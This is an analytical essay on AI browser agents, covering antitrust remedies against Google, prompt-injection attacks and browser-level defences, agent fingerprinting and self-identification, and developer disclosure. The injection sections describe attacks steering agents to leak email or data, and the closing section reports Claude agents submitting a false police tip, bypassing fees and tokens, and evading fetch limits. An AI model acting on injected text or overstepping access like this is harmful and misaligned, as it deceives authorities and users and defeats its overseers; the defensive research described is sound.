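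The government is no longer seeking a forced sale of Chrome. A footnote in the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, reads: "Plaintiffs do not cross-appeal the divestiture ruling." Its cross-appeal challenges only Judge Mehta's refusal to ban Google's search-related payments to companies such as Apple, Mozilla and Samsung.

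Mehta had agreed that a ban could stimulate competition. But he feared that phone makers and small browser developers would lose money they depend on, and that phones might become more expensive. He also thought that many companies would keep Google as the default without being paid, because their customers prefer it. Google would then get the same searches and save billions of dollars.

The government replies that Mehta considered these matters in the wrong order. It relies on a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court required the chemical company du Pont to give up its stake in General Motors, despite the cost to shareholders. The government reads that case to mean that a judge must first identify the remedies that would restore competition, and may weigh harm to third parties only when choosing among them. Mehta never decided whether his remedies would work without a payment ban. He acknowledged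 that leaving it out could make them less effective, and said he might return to the question later. The government says that may be too late, because Google could use its profits to buy the default positions that AI companies need now. State enforcers also warn that Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

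This legal argument is strong if the appeals court reads the 1961 case the same way, but Apple might still keep Google for free, as Mehta pointed out. A payment ban would remove the bidder most able to outspend an AI developer, so the developer could win a default position for much less, though it would still have to persuade Apple that its assistant was good enough. Mozilla and other small browser makers could lose much of their income, which would leave fewer independent browsers to compete with Chrome.

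Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling itself, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). If it wins, the remedies will be overturned too. Google also makes a narrower challenge to sharing search data and results with AI companies. The contract limits on Gemini are less vulnerable to that challenge because Google proposed including AI products in them.

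The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled one when the government filed its October brief. Google will keep Chrome in this case whatever the court decides, because nobody is asking it to order a sale.

A US court could make a company that has broken the law open its software to rivals. In the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, judges ordered the company to disclose technical information to makers of competing server software, even though withholding it was not part of the original violation. The Justice Department cites that order in its brief to defend the remedies for AI companies. The order could also be a precedent for giving rivals access to a browser's functions, but someone would first have to prove a violation for which such access was a suitable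 remedy.

### Digital markets rules in the EU and the UK

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places ongoing duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers, without requiring a court to find a monopoly first. The duties apply to particular products that the European Commission has designated. Chrome, Android and Google Search have been designated since September 2023, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Apple's Safari is also designated, but Microsoft's Edge is not.

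Designating a browser mainly protects users' choice of defaults. A gatekeeper must let people easily change settings that steer them to its own services. The European Commission's *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (April 2026) reported that people were increasingly choosing alternative browsers as their defaults, but its summary gave no figures.

The duty that matters most for agents is interoperability, which means giving other companies' services access to the same functions the gatekeeper's own services use. It applies to operating systems and virtual assistants, but not to browsers. On 16 July 2026 the Commission used it to order Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services free of charge. One of these is screen automation, the function behind Computer Control. Others let an assistant respond to a spoken wake word, read what is on the screen with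 the user's consent, or send a message through another app. Google must do most of this by 1 August 2027, and has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

A rival assistant could then buy groceries in a supermarket's Android app, as Gemini can. It might also be able to operate the phone's browser the same way, without being an extension. The order doesn't cover Chrome on computers, where the ChatGPT and Claude extensions run. If Google withdrew the debugger permission there, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rely on another part of the DMA or on ordinary competition law.

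Google also keeps some control over who gets access to Android. For five of the features, including screen automation, the European Commission lets it exclude services that don't meet privacy and security standards. Google must publish its final terms by 1 May 2027. Outside certifiers will take part alongside Google, and each application must receive an answer within four weeks.

Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economics think tank, had expected the order to prevent a monopoly in AI services, but it was judging the April draft. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares that draft with the final version and objects that certification gives Google back some of the discretion the draft had taken away. The deadlines and outside certifiers should make it harder for Google to stall an application. How much discretion Google has will depend on the terms, which it hasn't published yet.

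In a separate decision on the same day, the Commission required Google to share anonymised search data with competitors from January 2027. Developers of AI chatbots that offer search can apply for access. Both the EU and the United States have now ordered Google to share search data with AI companies, but neither has written specific rules for agents in Chrome.

The EU's Digital Markets Act has no separate category for AI assistants. In its 2026 review, the Commission decided against adding one for generative AI, as Tech Policy Press explains in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that an AI company can become a gatekeeper only if its product fits an existing category, such as search engine, web browser or virtual assistant. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants the Commission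 to designate the leading assistants as virtual assistants immediately. This could eventually put duties on OpenAI as well as Google. A company that makes both a popular assistant and a browser might then have to give competitors access to some of the assistant's functions.

In the United Kingdom, a 2024 law lets the Competition and Markets Authority give a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write conduct requirements for that company. In October 2025 the regulator gave Google this status in general search. The decision covered the AI answers in Google's search results but left out the Gemini assistant, which the regulator said it would keep under review. Later that month the regulator gave Apple and Google the same status in mobile platforms, including their phone browsers and browser engines. The designations did not themselves impose conduct requirements,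 and those for mobile platforms do not cover Chrome on computers.

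## Safety controls that only the browser owner can build in

An AI agent reads pages written by strangers and acts in its user's accounts. The browser sits between the two, so its owner can block a harmful action even after a page has fooled the model. This gives a company like Google a safety argument for making both the browser and the agent, and for limiting what other companies' agents can do in the browser.

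### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the contents of web pages as one long text. It cannot reliably tell instructions from material it is only meant to read. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Suppose Ana asks an agent to choose a suit bag, and one of the product reviews contains instructions meant for the agent. The agent might pick a worse bag, or it might open her email, where she is still signed in, and forward her private messages to a stranger.

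*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of injected text: a website the attacker runs, a post or review on a legitimate site, and a third-party frame, such as an ad, on a legitimate page. An agent can therefore encounter injected text even if it avoids suspicious websites. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found third-party content on 92% of pages, and reports that injections aimed at agents have already appeared on live websites.

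The same-origin policy doesn't help much here, because it restricts scripts, not agents. Wang and colleagues used mock websites to measure how often an attack could make an agent copy private data from one site to another. Atlas copied the data in 99 of 150 runs. In BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, data also leaked without any attack in every run where one site appeared in a frame on the other. When the agent visited two harmless sites in turn, the researchers saw no leaks.

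Vardanyan considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to banking, email and company systems. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of working, the probability that at least one of 100 attacks would succeed would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Who can install which defence

| Who installs it | Defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Trains the model to ignore instructions in pages, or runs a filter that looks for attacks | Lowers the risk but guarantees nothing |
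| Browser owner | Limits which sites and data an agent can combine | Has to work out what each task needs |
| Website | Marks which parts of a page come from users or advertisers | Many sites won't do it, and some have reasons to do it dishonestly |
| User | Approves or refuses an action | People stop reading the prompts |

Agent developers train models to give the user's instructions priority over anything in a page. This makes attacks harder, but attackers who can keep adjusting their attempts have repeatedly got past it. Iqbal quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Filters also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested five of them on pages with and without attacks. One, WebSentinel, missed almost no attacks but also flagged between 6% and 44% of the harmless pages, depending on the site. Another, BrowseSafe, missed between 41% and 64% of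 the attacks.

A website's operator knows best which parts of its pages are reviews and which are its own, but it might not label them honestly. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the draft minutes of a discussion among browser engineers and others, records an objection from a publisher's developer, who said that a publisher that doesn't want agents reading its work would mark all its articles as untrusted and all its ads as trusted.

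Asking the user works only if the question comes up at the right moment and the user reads it. Another participant called confirmation fatigue the biggest problem with relying on people. The browser may also fail to ask. According to Iqbal, when researchers told Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop, in some runs it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking.

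Browser owners can take some decisions away from both the model and the user. OpenAI barred the agent in Atlas from using saved passwords or autofill, downloading files, or installing extensions. The programmer Simon Willison was still unconvinced on launch day. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, he wrote that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. He later added that OpenAI's security chief had published a detailed explanation the day after launch.

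### Google's design for Chrome

Google announced more ambitious limits in December 2025. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) assumes that the model planning the task is vulnerable, because it has to read web pages. Google trains that model on known attacks and adds other checks around it.

One control is a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic. It compares each action the planning model proposes with what the user asked for, then approves or rejects it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If Ana asked for a suit bag and the planner proposes opening her email, the critic should reject that action. The planner then tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to Ana.

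Chrome also limits the sites an agent can use for a task. The agent can read from sites on a read-only list, and can both read and act on sites on a read-writable list. For Ana's task, a luggage review site might be read-only and the shop read-writable, while her email would be on neither list. Chrome keeps frames from unrelated sites, including many ads, out of the model's input. When the planner requests a new site, a gating function that has not been exposed to any web content decides whether the task calls for it. If the model composes a web address itself, a further check allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

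The agent asks the user before it opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, and before Chrome signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. It also tries to stop and ask before making a purchase or payment or sending a message. A classifier checks each page for injected instructions. Google tests these controls with automated attacks, sends out fixes through Chrome's updates, and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious flaws.

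Google announced the design before it had built all of it. The first version had only the read-writable list, so an agent that could read a site could also act there. Parker writes that Google tracks how often its test attacks succeed, but gives no figures.

The site lists leave two gaps. First, an agent that can write on the shop's site could still post Ana's home address in a public review there. Second, Chrome sorts content by the site it belongs to, but outside companies' scripts often write directly into the main page, where their text looks like the site's own. Iqbal found that the browser's standard labels missed 58.7% of the elements that outside companies had created or changed on the home pages of 1,270 popular websites. Most of the missed elements were presumably harmless, but hiding frames would not block the harmful ones.

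Small deviations are harder for the critic to catch. At the W3C discussion, one participant asked what would stop a site from steering an agent towards a slightly overpriced product. The agent would still be buying what the user wanted. Another participant replied that he found this less frightening than a comment on a shop's page giving an attacker access to someone's email, which firm limits on sites could prevent. Chrome's design is much better suited to preventing that kind of email theft than to preventing small overcharges.

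### A same-origin policy for agents

Wang and colleagues propose extending the old policy to the agent. Their system, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. If the agent summarises or combines data, the result gets all the labels of the original data. Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's site, and if they differ, it pauses and asks the user. Ana's passport number would carry the airline's label, so the agent could not put it into a hotel's form without her approval.

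The researchers built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, and violations in their tests fell to zero. They count a transfer the user approves as legitimate, so the protection still depends on Ana refusing the bad ones. The agent completed about as many tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer.

SOPGuard relies on the model to identify which earlier data a new piece of text derives from, and an attacker could try to corrupt that judgement. Attacks of this kind raised the violation rate only slightly. The two strongest models labelled data accurately even after reading pages from ten sites, but a smaller model was less accurate.

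Zverev and colleagues argue that the policy itself isn't sufficient, because an agent can leak private account details in a public comment on the same site. They also argue that it isn't necessary, because many ordinary tasks have to move data between sites, such as collecting laptop specifications from several shops into an online notebook. In their tests, between 53% and 73% of attacks got past SOPGuard, depending on the model. These figures describe a worst case, because the researchers assumed that whenever a model reads an attacker's text, the attacker controls everything the model does next. The tests also included attacks within a single site, which SOPGuard was not designed to stop.

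### Limits based on what page elements mean

A browser already tracks what each part of a page can do. A link opens another page, a form sends its contents somewhere, and a heading does neither. An agent that reads the whole page as text loses these distinctions, so words in a heading can cause it to press a button elsewhere.

Iqbal's system, INTACT, shows the model one page element at a time, along with the user's request and a list of the actions chosen so far. The model decides whether the task needs that element. Ordinary code then checks that the element allows the action, and asks the user before acting on anything that an outside company created or changed. A malicious review can still affect the model's decision about that review, but a paragraph of text can't be clicked.

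Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real home pages and told the model to obey them, to see what a fully persuaded agent could do. With a conventional planner that read the page at once, 73.1% of attacks succeeded. With INTACT, 12.8% got through the planner, and all of those ended in a request for the user's consent. On harmless pages, 979 of the 1,091 tasks would have needed no consent, which should reduce consent fatigue.

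The main drawback is slower planning, which took a median of 83 seconds, up from 2.5. The cost of the model also roughly doubled, to about half a cent per task. Iqbal estimates that running the model's decisions in parallel would cut the planning time to about 12 seconds. On 3.7% of tasks, only the conventional planner chose suitable elements. That figure may understate the loss, since another run of the same model judged the plans and nobody carried them out. INTACT also can't compare values in different elements, so it would struggle to find Ana the cheapest bag.

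### Masking untrusted content

A simpler idea is to keep strangers' text away from the agent. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces reviews, comments and ads with numbered placeholders. If the agent needs something from one of them, it sends a question to a second model, which can read the text but can't act. The second model can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. The agent can therefore learn that a reviewer's zip broke without reading anything the reviewer wrote.

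The researchers tested masking against strengthened attacks with 12 goals on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% when the agent's instructions included a warning, and never with masking. Across ten purpose-built websites, agents completed as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, some tasks failed at first because the answer was a name or an email address, which the second model wasn't allowed to pass on. These tasks succeeded once a user could approve the text.

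This protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers wrongly marked a single element as trusted, attacks succeeded 6% of the time, nearly as often as with the warning alone. Labeling each real site by hand took 15 to 30 rules. A model given only the page's structure could write the rules instead, but it missed 5.8% of the kinds of untrusted element on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. An attacker can also still make the second model choose a false answer from the permitted ones, such as "yes" when it should say "no".

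*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a layer between the agent and the browser that infers the labels for every page, so websites don't have to change. For each button or link, a model decides whether the task needs it. The model is given only that element and the parts of the page that enclose it, so text elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. The layer then removes or disables whatever the task doesn't need. If Ana asks the agent to buy a bag, it never gets a working button for her account settings.

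In tests with three types of malicious pop-up, the defence cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 85.5% to 0.7%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed on harmless pages from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine. When attacks were present, however, the defence raised task completion from 4.5% to 23.0%, because the pop-ups rarely diverted the agent.

### How the proposals compare

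Zverev and colleagues ran the only direct comparison, using 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks on 28 linked mock websites. They included their own system, SPIDES, which gives each part of a page one label for whether the site's owner vouches for it and another for who may receive it. Untrusted and private content is hidden from the agent at first. The agent can reveal some of it, but after reading untrusted text it needs the user's approval for anything consequential, such as placing an order.

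No attack beat SPIDES, even in the worst case, while about 5% to 7% beat masking by feeding the agent false answers. SPIDES completed between 67% and 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. It completed more than masking did with every model. It asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers assumed that users can always tell safe requests from dangerous ones. They also designed the test sites and gave them perfect labels, which few real sites have.

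The other results come from different attacks on different sites, so the table can't rank the systems.

| System | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks | Other costs and needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | Cross-site leaks fell to 0% | No measurable loss | 2–6% more time; user approval for transfers |
| INTACT | 73.1% fell to 12.8%, all as consent requests | 3.7% lost function | 2.1 times the cost, 34 times the planning time |
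| Masking | 17% fell to 0% | Little or no loss, except where the answer is free text | Up to 1.84 times the cost; correct labels |
| Prismata | 85.5% fell to 0.7% | Completion fell from 29.9% to 26.6% | Extra model calls on each new page |
| SPIDES | 0% in the worst case | 67–86% completed | Labels from websites; 1.84 approvals per task |

### Does safety require one owner?

These results are good evidence that limits outside the model work better than relying on the model alone, but much weaker evidence that the agent's developer has to own the browser. Iqbal used an unmodified copy of Chromium. Prismata, masking and SPIDES also worked through software around the browser or inside the page. Only Wang and colleagues changed a browser, and it was open source. In every case the researchers controlled the agent's own software, as any agent developer does, including what the model saw and which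 of its actions went ahead.

Iqbal's software uses code inside the page to track who wrote each element, and a hostile script there could tamper with it. Building that code into the browser would put it out of the script's reach. A browser can also sign in to a site without giving the agent the password. A participant in the W3C discussion had seen agent software that instead asked users to put their master password in a settings file.

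Google goes further in its marketing to businesses, calling the browser "one of the easiest and safest places" for employees and agents to work together. That might be true, but a business can't tell from it whether Google's agent is safer there than another company's.

A large browser owner can also update many users at once, but this is a safety advantage only if it ships fixes faster than smaller owners do. Suppose every agentic browser has one serious flaw a year. If a single browser with 300 million users fixes its flaw in two days, the total exposure is 600 million user-days. If three browsers with 100 million users each take six days, the total is 1.8 billion. If the smaller browsers also took two days, the totals would be equal. Agent developers can also change a model on their own servers without touching the browser, so part of this advantage doesn't depend on owning one.

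Those sums leave out how attackers would respond. A flaw in the single browser exposes all 300 million people together, which gives attackers reason to put much more effort into finding one. If that effort tripled the number of successful attacks, it would cancel out the benefit of faster fixes. A trick that works on a shared agent also works on every copy, while people, as one participant in the W3C discussion observed, vary in what fools them. Smaller browsers share some of this risk because many of them use the same few models and nearly all use Chromium.

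A company that makes both the browser and the agent also has to police itself. Google decides which sites count as relevant to a task and how often Gemini stops to ask. Asking less often makes Gemini less annoying to use but riskier. Google says it will adjust its limits to reduce "unnecessary friction while improving security". That is a reasonable aim, but Google also decides which friction is unnecessary. The critic is also a Gemini model, so it may miss some of the same problems as the planner. At the W3C discussion, one participant wanted to treat the browser and the agent as separate so that the browser could enforce fixed rules on an unpredictable agent. This is a good argument for putting controls in the browser, and it applies at least as well when another company makes the agent.

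A browser owner could also use security as an excuse to shut out rivals. Google could truthfully call the debugger permission dangerous and withdraw it, and as with the ad blockers, it would be hard to separate the safety reason from the commercial one. So far Google has left the permission in place. One useful test of a future restriction would be whether Gemini has to meet the same standard. Another would be whether Google could have removed the danger without disabling other agents, for instance by limiting an extension to the sites a task needs instead of taking away its ability to click.

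### What extensions and independent browsers can match

An independent browser can offer nearly everything Google describes. Its developer can change Chromium's code, keep lists of permitted sites, hide content from the model and sign in without revealing passwords. BrowserOS with SOPGuard already tracks each piece of data and asks before the data moves to another site, even if the task involves both sites. Google's published design does not include this control. Maintaining the defences is harder, because the developer has to test them against new attacks and carry its changes through every Chromium update. A small company may not have the staff for this, and Google's bounties and automated attack tests are expensive to copy.

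An extension can also match many of these controls. Its developer can run a separate critic, refuse to act on certain sites, mask reviews and ask the user before a payment. INTACT controls Chromium through the same tools that extensions can use with the debugger permission, so an extension could probably do most of what INTACT does.

An extension that can read and change every website enforces its own list of permitted sites. If an attack or a bug gets past that code, Chrome will let the extension open Ana's email, because Chrome has no record that her task was only about luggage. In Google's design, by contrast, Chrome can withhold the email page from Gemini regardless of what the planner requests.

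Google could close most of this gap by letting any agent declare to Chrome which sites a task needs. Chrome would then show the user the list and restrict the agent to those sites. Other developers would have to accept Chrome's limits, and Google would have to check that a rival's list was accurate, which is harder than checking its own. But Ana would get the browser's protection whichever agent she chose.

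## Who can see what an agent does

Some mistakes will get past any set of controls, and then somebody has to notice them. Suppose Ana asks for a suit bag under €70 and her agent orders one for €95. The shop receives a normal order from a customer it knows. To spot the mistake, someone has to compare the order with Ana's request.

### One order, six observers

The table covers an agent that works in a browser on Ana's computer. The last column describes common practice, which varies between companies and countries.

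| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see | How long the evidence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her request, the shop's confirmation and whatever record the agent shows her | Steps the agent took while she wasn't watching, if it shows no record | Until she or the developer deletes it |
| Agent developer | Her request, the pages the model read and the actions it chose | What happened later, such as a complaint to the shop | Depends on the developer's policy and Ana's settings |
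| Browser owner, if it is another company | Whatever the browser sends back, which may be nothing | Her request to the agent | Depends on the owner's policy; the history on her computer lasts until she or the browser clears it |
| Shop | Her account, the order, and her typing and mouse movements if its scripts record them | Her request, and whether she or an agent clicked | Often years for orders, for tax and refunds; much less for server logs |
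| Employer, if she uses a work computer | The sites she visits, and more if it manages the browser | Why the agent acted, unless the developer supplies a log | Depends on company policy |
| Regulator | Nothing, until someone complains, reports the problem or hands over records | Anything the others have deleted | Only as long as the others keep it |

Apart from Ana, only the developer normally has both the request and the actions that followed, and it may not keep them for long. With Keep Activity turned off, for example, Google keeps new Gemini chats for 72 hours. If Ana first noticed the €95 on a bank statement two weeks later, the shop would still have the order, but Google might have no record of her request. Keeping the record longer would help her in this dispute, but it would also give the company more data to use for other purposes.

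Products differ in how much they show the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten gave a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, while six summarised their reasoning without a detailed trace. For many of the agents sold to businesses, public documents did not make clear whether an employer could monitor individual tasks.

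### Why a local agent looks like its user

Besides her cookies and, usually, Chrome's user-agent string, requests from an agent in Ana's own browser carry her home network address.

A shop can look more closely by running a script that collects a browser fingerprint, a combination of details such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores that helps sites recognise a particular machine. But the agent runs on Ana's machine, so the script collects the same details whether she or the agent is browsing. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran several agents on one Mac and found that Atlas, Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent Browser Use produced identical fingerprints.

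Cloud browsers are easier to spot because they have the fingerprint of a server. ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's computers, always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. It sometimes reported running on a Mac but still pasted text with Ctrl+V, the shortcut for Windows and Linux. Manus, a cloud agent owned by Meta, nearly always reported a Linux machine with no installed fonts.

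### The FP-Agent study

The researchers tested whether they could identify an agent by its behaviour when its fingerprint was not enough. They built a website with tasks for booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each: the five already named (Atlas, Claude, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent and Manus), Comet, and Skyvern, another open-source agent. The researchers also recruited 56 undergraduates, who made 546 visits on their own computers.

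Scripts on the site recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Human visitors moved the mouse in a continuous path, but every agent's pointer jumped straight to whatever it was about to click. People also typed much more slowly and less evenly. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted their text, and Claude normally filled a field in one step without pressing any keys. Manus typed, but left only 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes on average. The agents scrolled in jumps, and some moved directly to the element they needed, probably because they had located it in the page's code.

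The researchers turned these recordings into 50 behavioural measurements and 418 fingerprint features, then trained a program called FP-Agent to sort visits into eight groups, one for each agent and one for people. They trained it on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. They scored it with F₁, which combines precision *P* (the share of visits labelled "Comet", for example, that really came from Comet) and recall *R* (the share of Comet's visits that got that label):

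F₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect score is 1. In a harder version of the test, they trained the program on two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

| Signals | F₁ on familiar tasks | F₁ on an unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested, since it doesn't depend on the task |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The combined scores probably overstate how well this would work on a real website. All the local agents ran on a few machines belonging to the researchers, while the students used their own laptops, so the program could learn to associate a particular MacBook with an agent. On a real site, Ana and her agent would share a computer, and the fingerprint could not tell them apart. The behavioural scores are a better guide, and they fell sharply on an unfamiliar task. Some of that fall may be because the program confused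 one agent with another, which matters less to a shop that only wants to know whether a person is there. The pointer's jumps should still be a strong clue.

The study also has too few people to show how often a site would mistake a customer for an agent. The test portion contained only about 109 human visits, so a program that wrongly labelled 2.7% of people would still mislabel none of them about one time in 20. The students probably also used computers in similar ways. Someone who navigates by keyboard or with a screen reader may hardly move a mouse, and a detector trained on students could take that person for an agent.

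Even a small rate of wrongly flagging people matters, because most visitors are people. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visits a day, of which 1,000 come from agents. A detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people would flag 950 agents and 1,980 people. If the shop blocked every flagged visitor, it would turn away about twice as many people as agents.

Timing is another constraint. Accuracy levelled off after about a minute with both kinds of signal combined, but took about three minutes to level off with behaviour alone. Most of the agents had finished their task by then.

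The researchers compared FP-Agent with Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots. Six of the seven agents still completed every task with the controls turned on, so a small website can't count on the free controls. The controls blocked some requests connected with Claude and Comet, but those came from the companies' servers, not from the agents on the researchers' machines. The comparison favours FP-Agent, which had trained on the same agents on the same site, and it doesn't cover the services that Cloudflare sells to larger customers.

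None of the agents seemed to be trying to hide. Many of the signals came from arbitrary choices in their software, such as a line in Browser Use's code that sets the pause between keystrokes. A developer could vary the pauses and make the pointer follow a curved path. Claude switched from filling fields to typing as soon as the researchers told it to, although it typed far too fast for a person. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria expect an arms race like the one between websites and older bots. This kind of detection will probably work until blocking is common enough to make imitating a person worth a developer's effort. After that, an ordinary software update could defeat much of it.

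### Agents that identify themselves

A site wouldn't need to guess if agents identified themselves. A user-agent string can do this, but anyone can copy one. Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, makes the label much harder to fake:

1. The developer creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign part of each request it sends.
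3. The website checks the signature against the published key. If they match, the request came from someone who holds the secret key.

The signature identifies the agent's operator, but the shop can't learn from it who the user is, what she asked for or whether the agent is following her instructions. It would still help in the dispute over the €95 bag, because the shop could use it to show that an agent had placed the order.

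Several bot-detection companies now check for these signatures, but at the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the index that signed its requests. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern among the agents that did not. OpenAI thus signed requests from its cloud agent but not from the agent in Atlas, its own browser, even though it could have changed any part of that software.

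The difference between a server and a home computer may explain this. A shop is likely to distrust requests from a data centre, so a cloud agent benefits from proving whose it is. An agent on Ana's computer already looks like Ana to the shop, so it has less reason to identify itself. Signing requests is also harder on a home computer, because a secret key inside a program that millions of people download won't stay secret for long. The developer could sign each request on its own servers instead, but it would then learn about every request the agent made.

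Developers also have a commercial reason not to sign their agents' requests. A site that recognises an agent can block it, charge it or show it a different page. In the FP-Agent study, Manus was the only agent that Cloudflare's controls fully blocked, probably because it was the only one that identified itself in a way they recognised. If agents that identify themselves lose access while others keep it, a developer that signs puts its own users at a disadvantage.

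Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for someone, so rules written for crawlers shouldn't apply to them. The comparison is reasonable for a single order, since a shop doesn't ask whether the customer or a secretary is placing it. It is weaker when the agent makes a mistake, because a secretary could explain what happened. Amazon did not accept the argument and threatened legal action because Comet wasn't identifying itself.

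Web Bot Auth is voluntary, so even wide adoption would leave out the operators that sites most want to catch. An unsigned request could come from a person, from a developer that hasn't adopted the standard or from a criminal, and a site would still need something like FP-Agent to tell them apart.

### What developers disclose

Someone who can't watch an agent at work can still read what its developer has published. Staufer and colleagues compiled the index by searching public documents, websites and demonstrations for 45 pieces of information about each agent. They didn't test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but made substantive comments on only four of the 30.

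For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented default practice of telling people that the agent is AI. Seven agents had stable, published user-agent strings and network addresses that a site could check. Six used strings like Chrome's and local or home network addresses, which makes their visits look like a person's.

Developers published even less about safety. Of 240 safety entries, 135 had no public information. Information was missing for 66% of the entries for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Only four agents had a document reporting safety tests of the agent as a whole: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Tests of the underlying model don't fully replace these, because whether an agent buys the wrong bag also depends on its tools, its memory and the rules for asking the user.

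Perplexity gave Comet a lot of freedom but disclosed little about its safety. The researchers put it among the most autonomous agents in the index and reported that users couldn't easily intervene once it had started a task. They found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, no outside testing and no published benchmark results. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but not how it tested Comet or what the results were.

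The index distinguishes "none found" from "none", and Comet's entries are "none found". Perplexity may have run tests that it never published, and it may have released more since December 2025. But for Ana, an unpublished test is not much better than no test, because she can't use it to choose between browsers.

Outsiders have found serious faults in Comet. Anyone can install the browser and attack it on a test page, as security researchers did several times in 2025. Such tests can show what the agent might do, but only records of other people's sessions could show what it has done in them.

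### The false tip in Philadelphia

A case from an internal test at Anthropic, not from a consumer's browser, shows what can happen when the developer holds the only useful record. On 18 July 2026 a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out. It filled in the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases.

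The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

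The police learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The model had sent it 81 days earlier. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In a statement, they said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

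The spam filter, which had nothing to do with AI oversight, prevented most of the harm. If it had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist. The police had the full text of the tip the whole time but didn't know that a model had written it. Anthropic could have found that in its own records on the day.

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after notifying the police. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a fee or access-token requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed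 the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal.

The company attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It is changing its training, and has turned off live internet access for internal evaluations until it knows that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report, notes that the cases came to light in a review that began in July, and infers that Anthropic knew too little about what its software was doing in real time. That seems fair in the case of the tip. But nobody has said which day Anthropic found it, so we can't tell how much of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed and how much passed before it reported.

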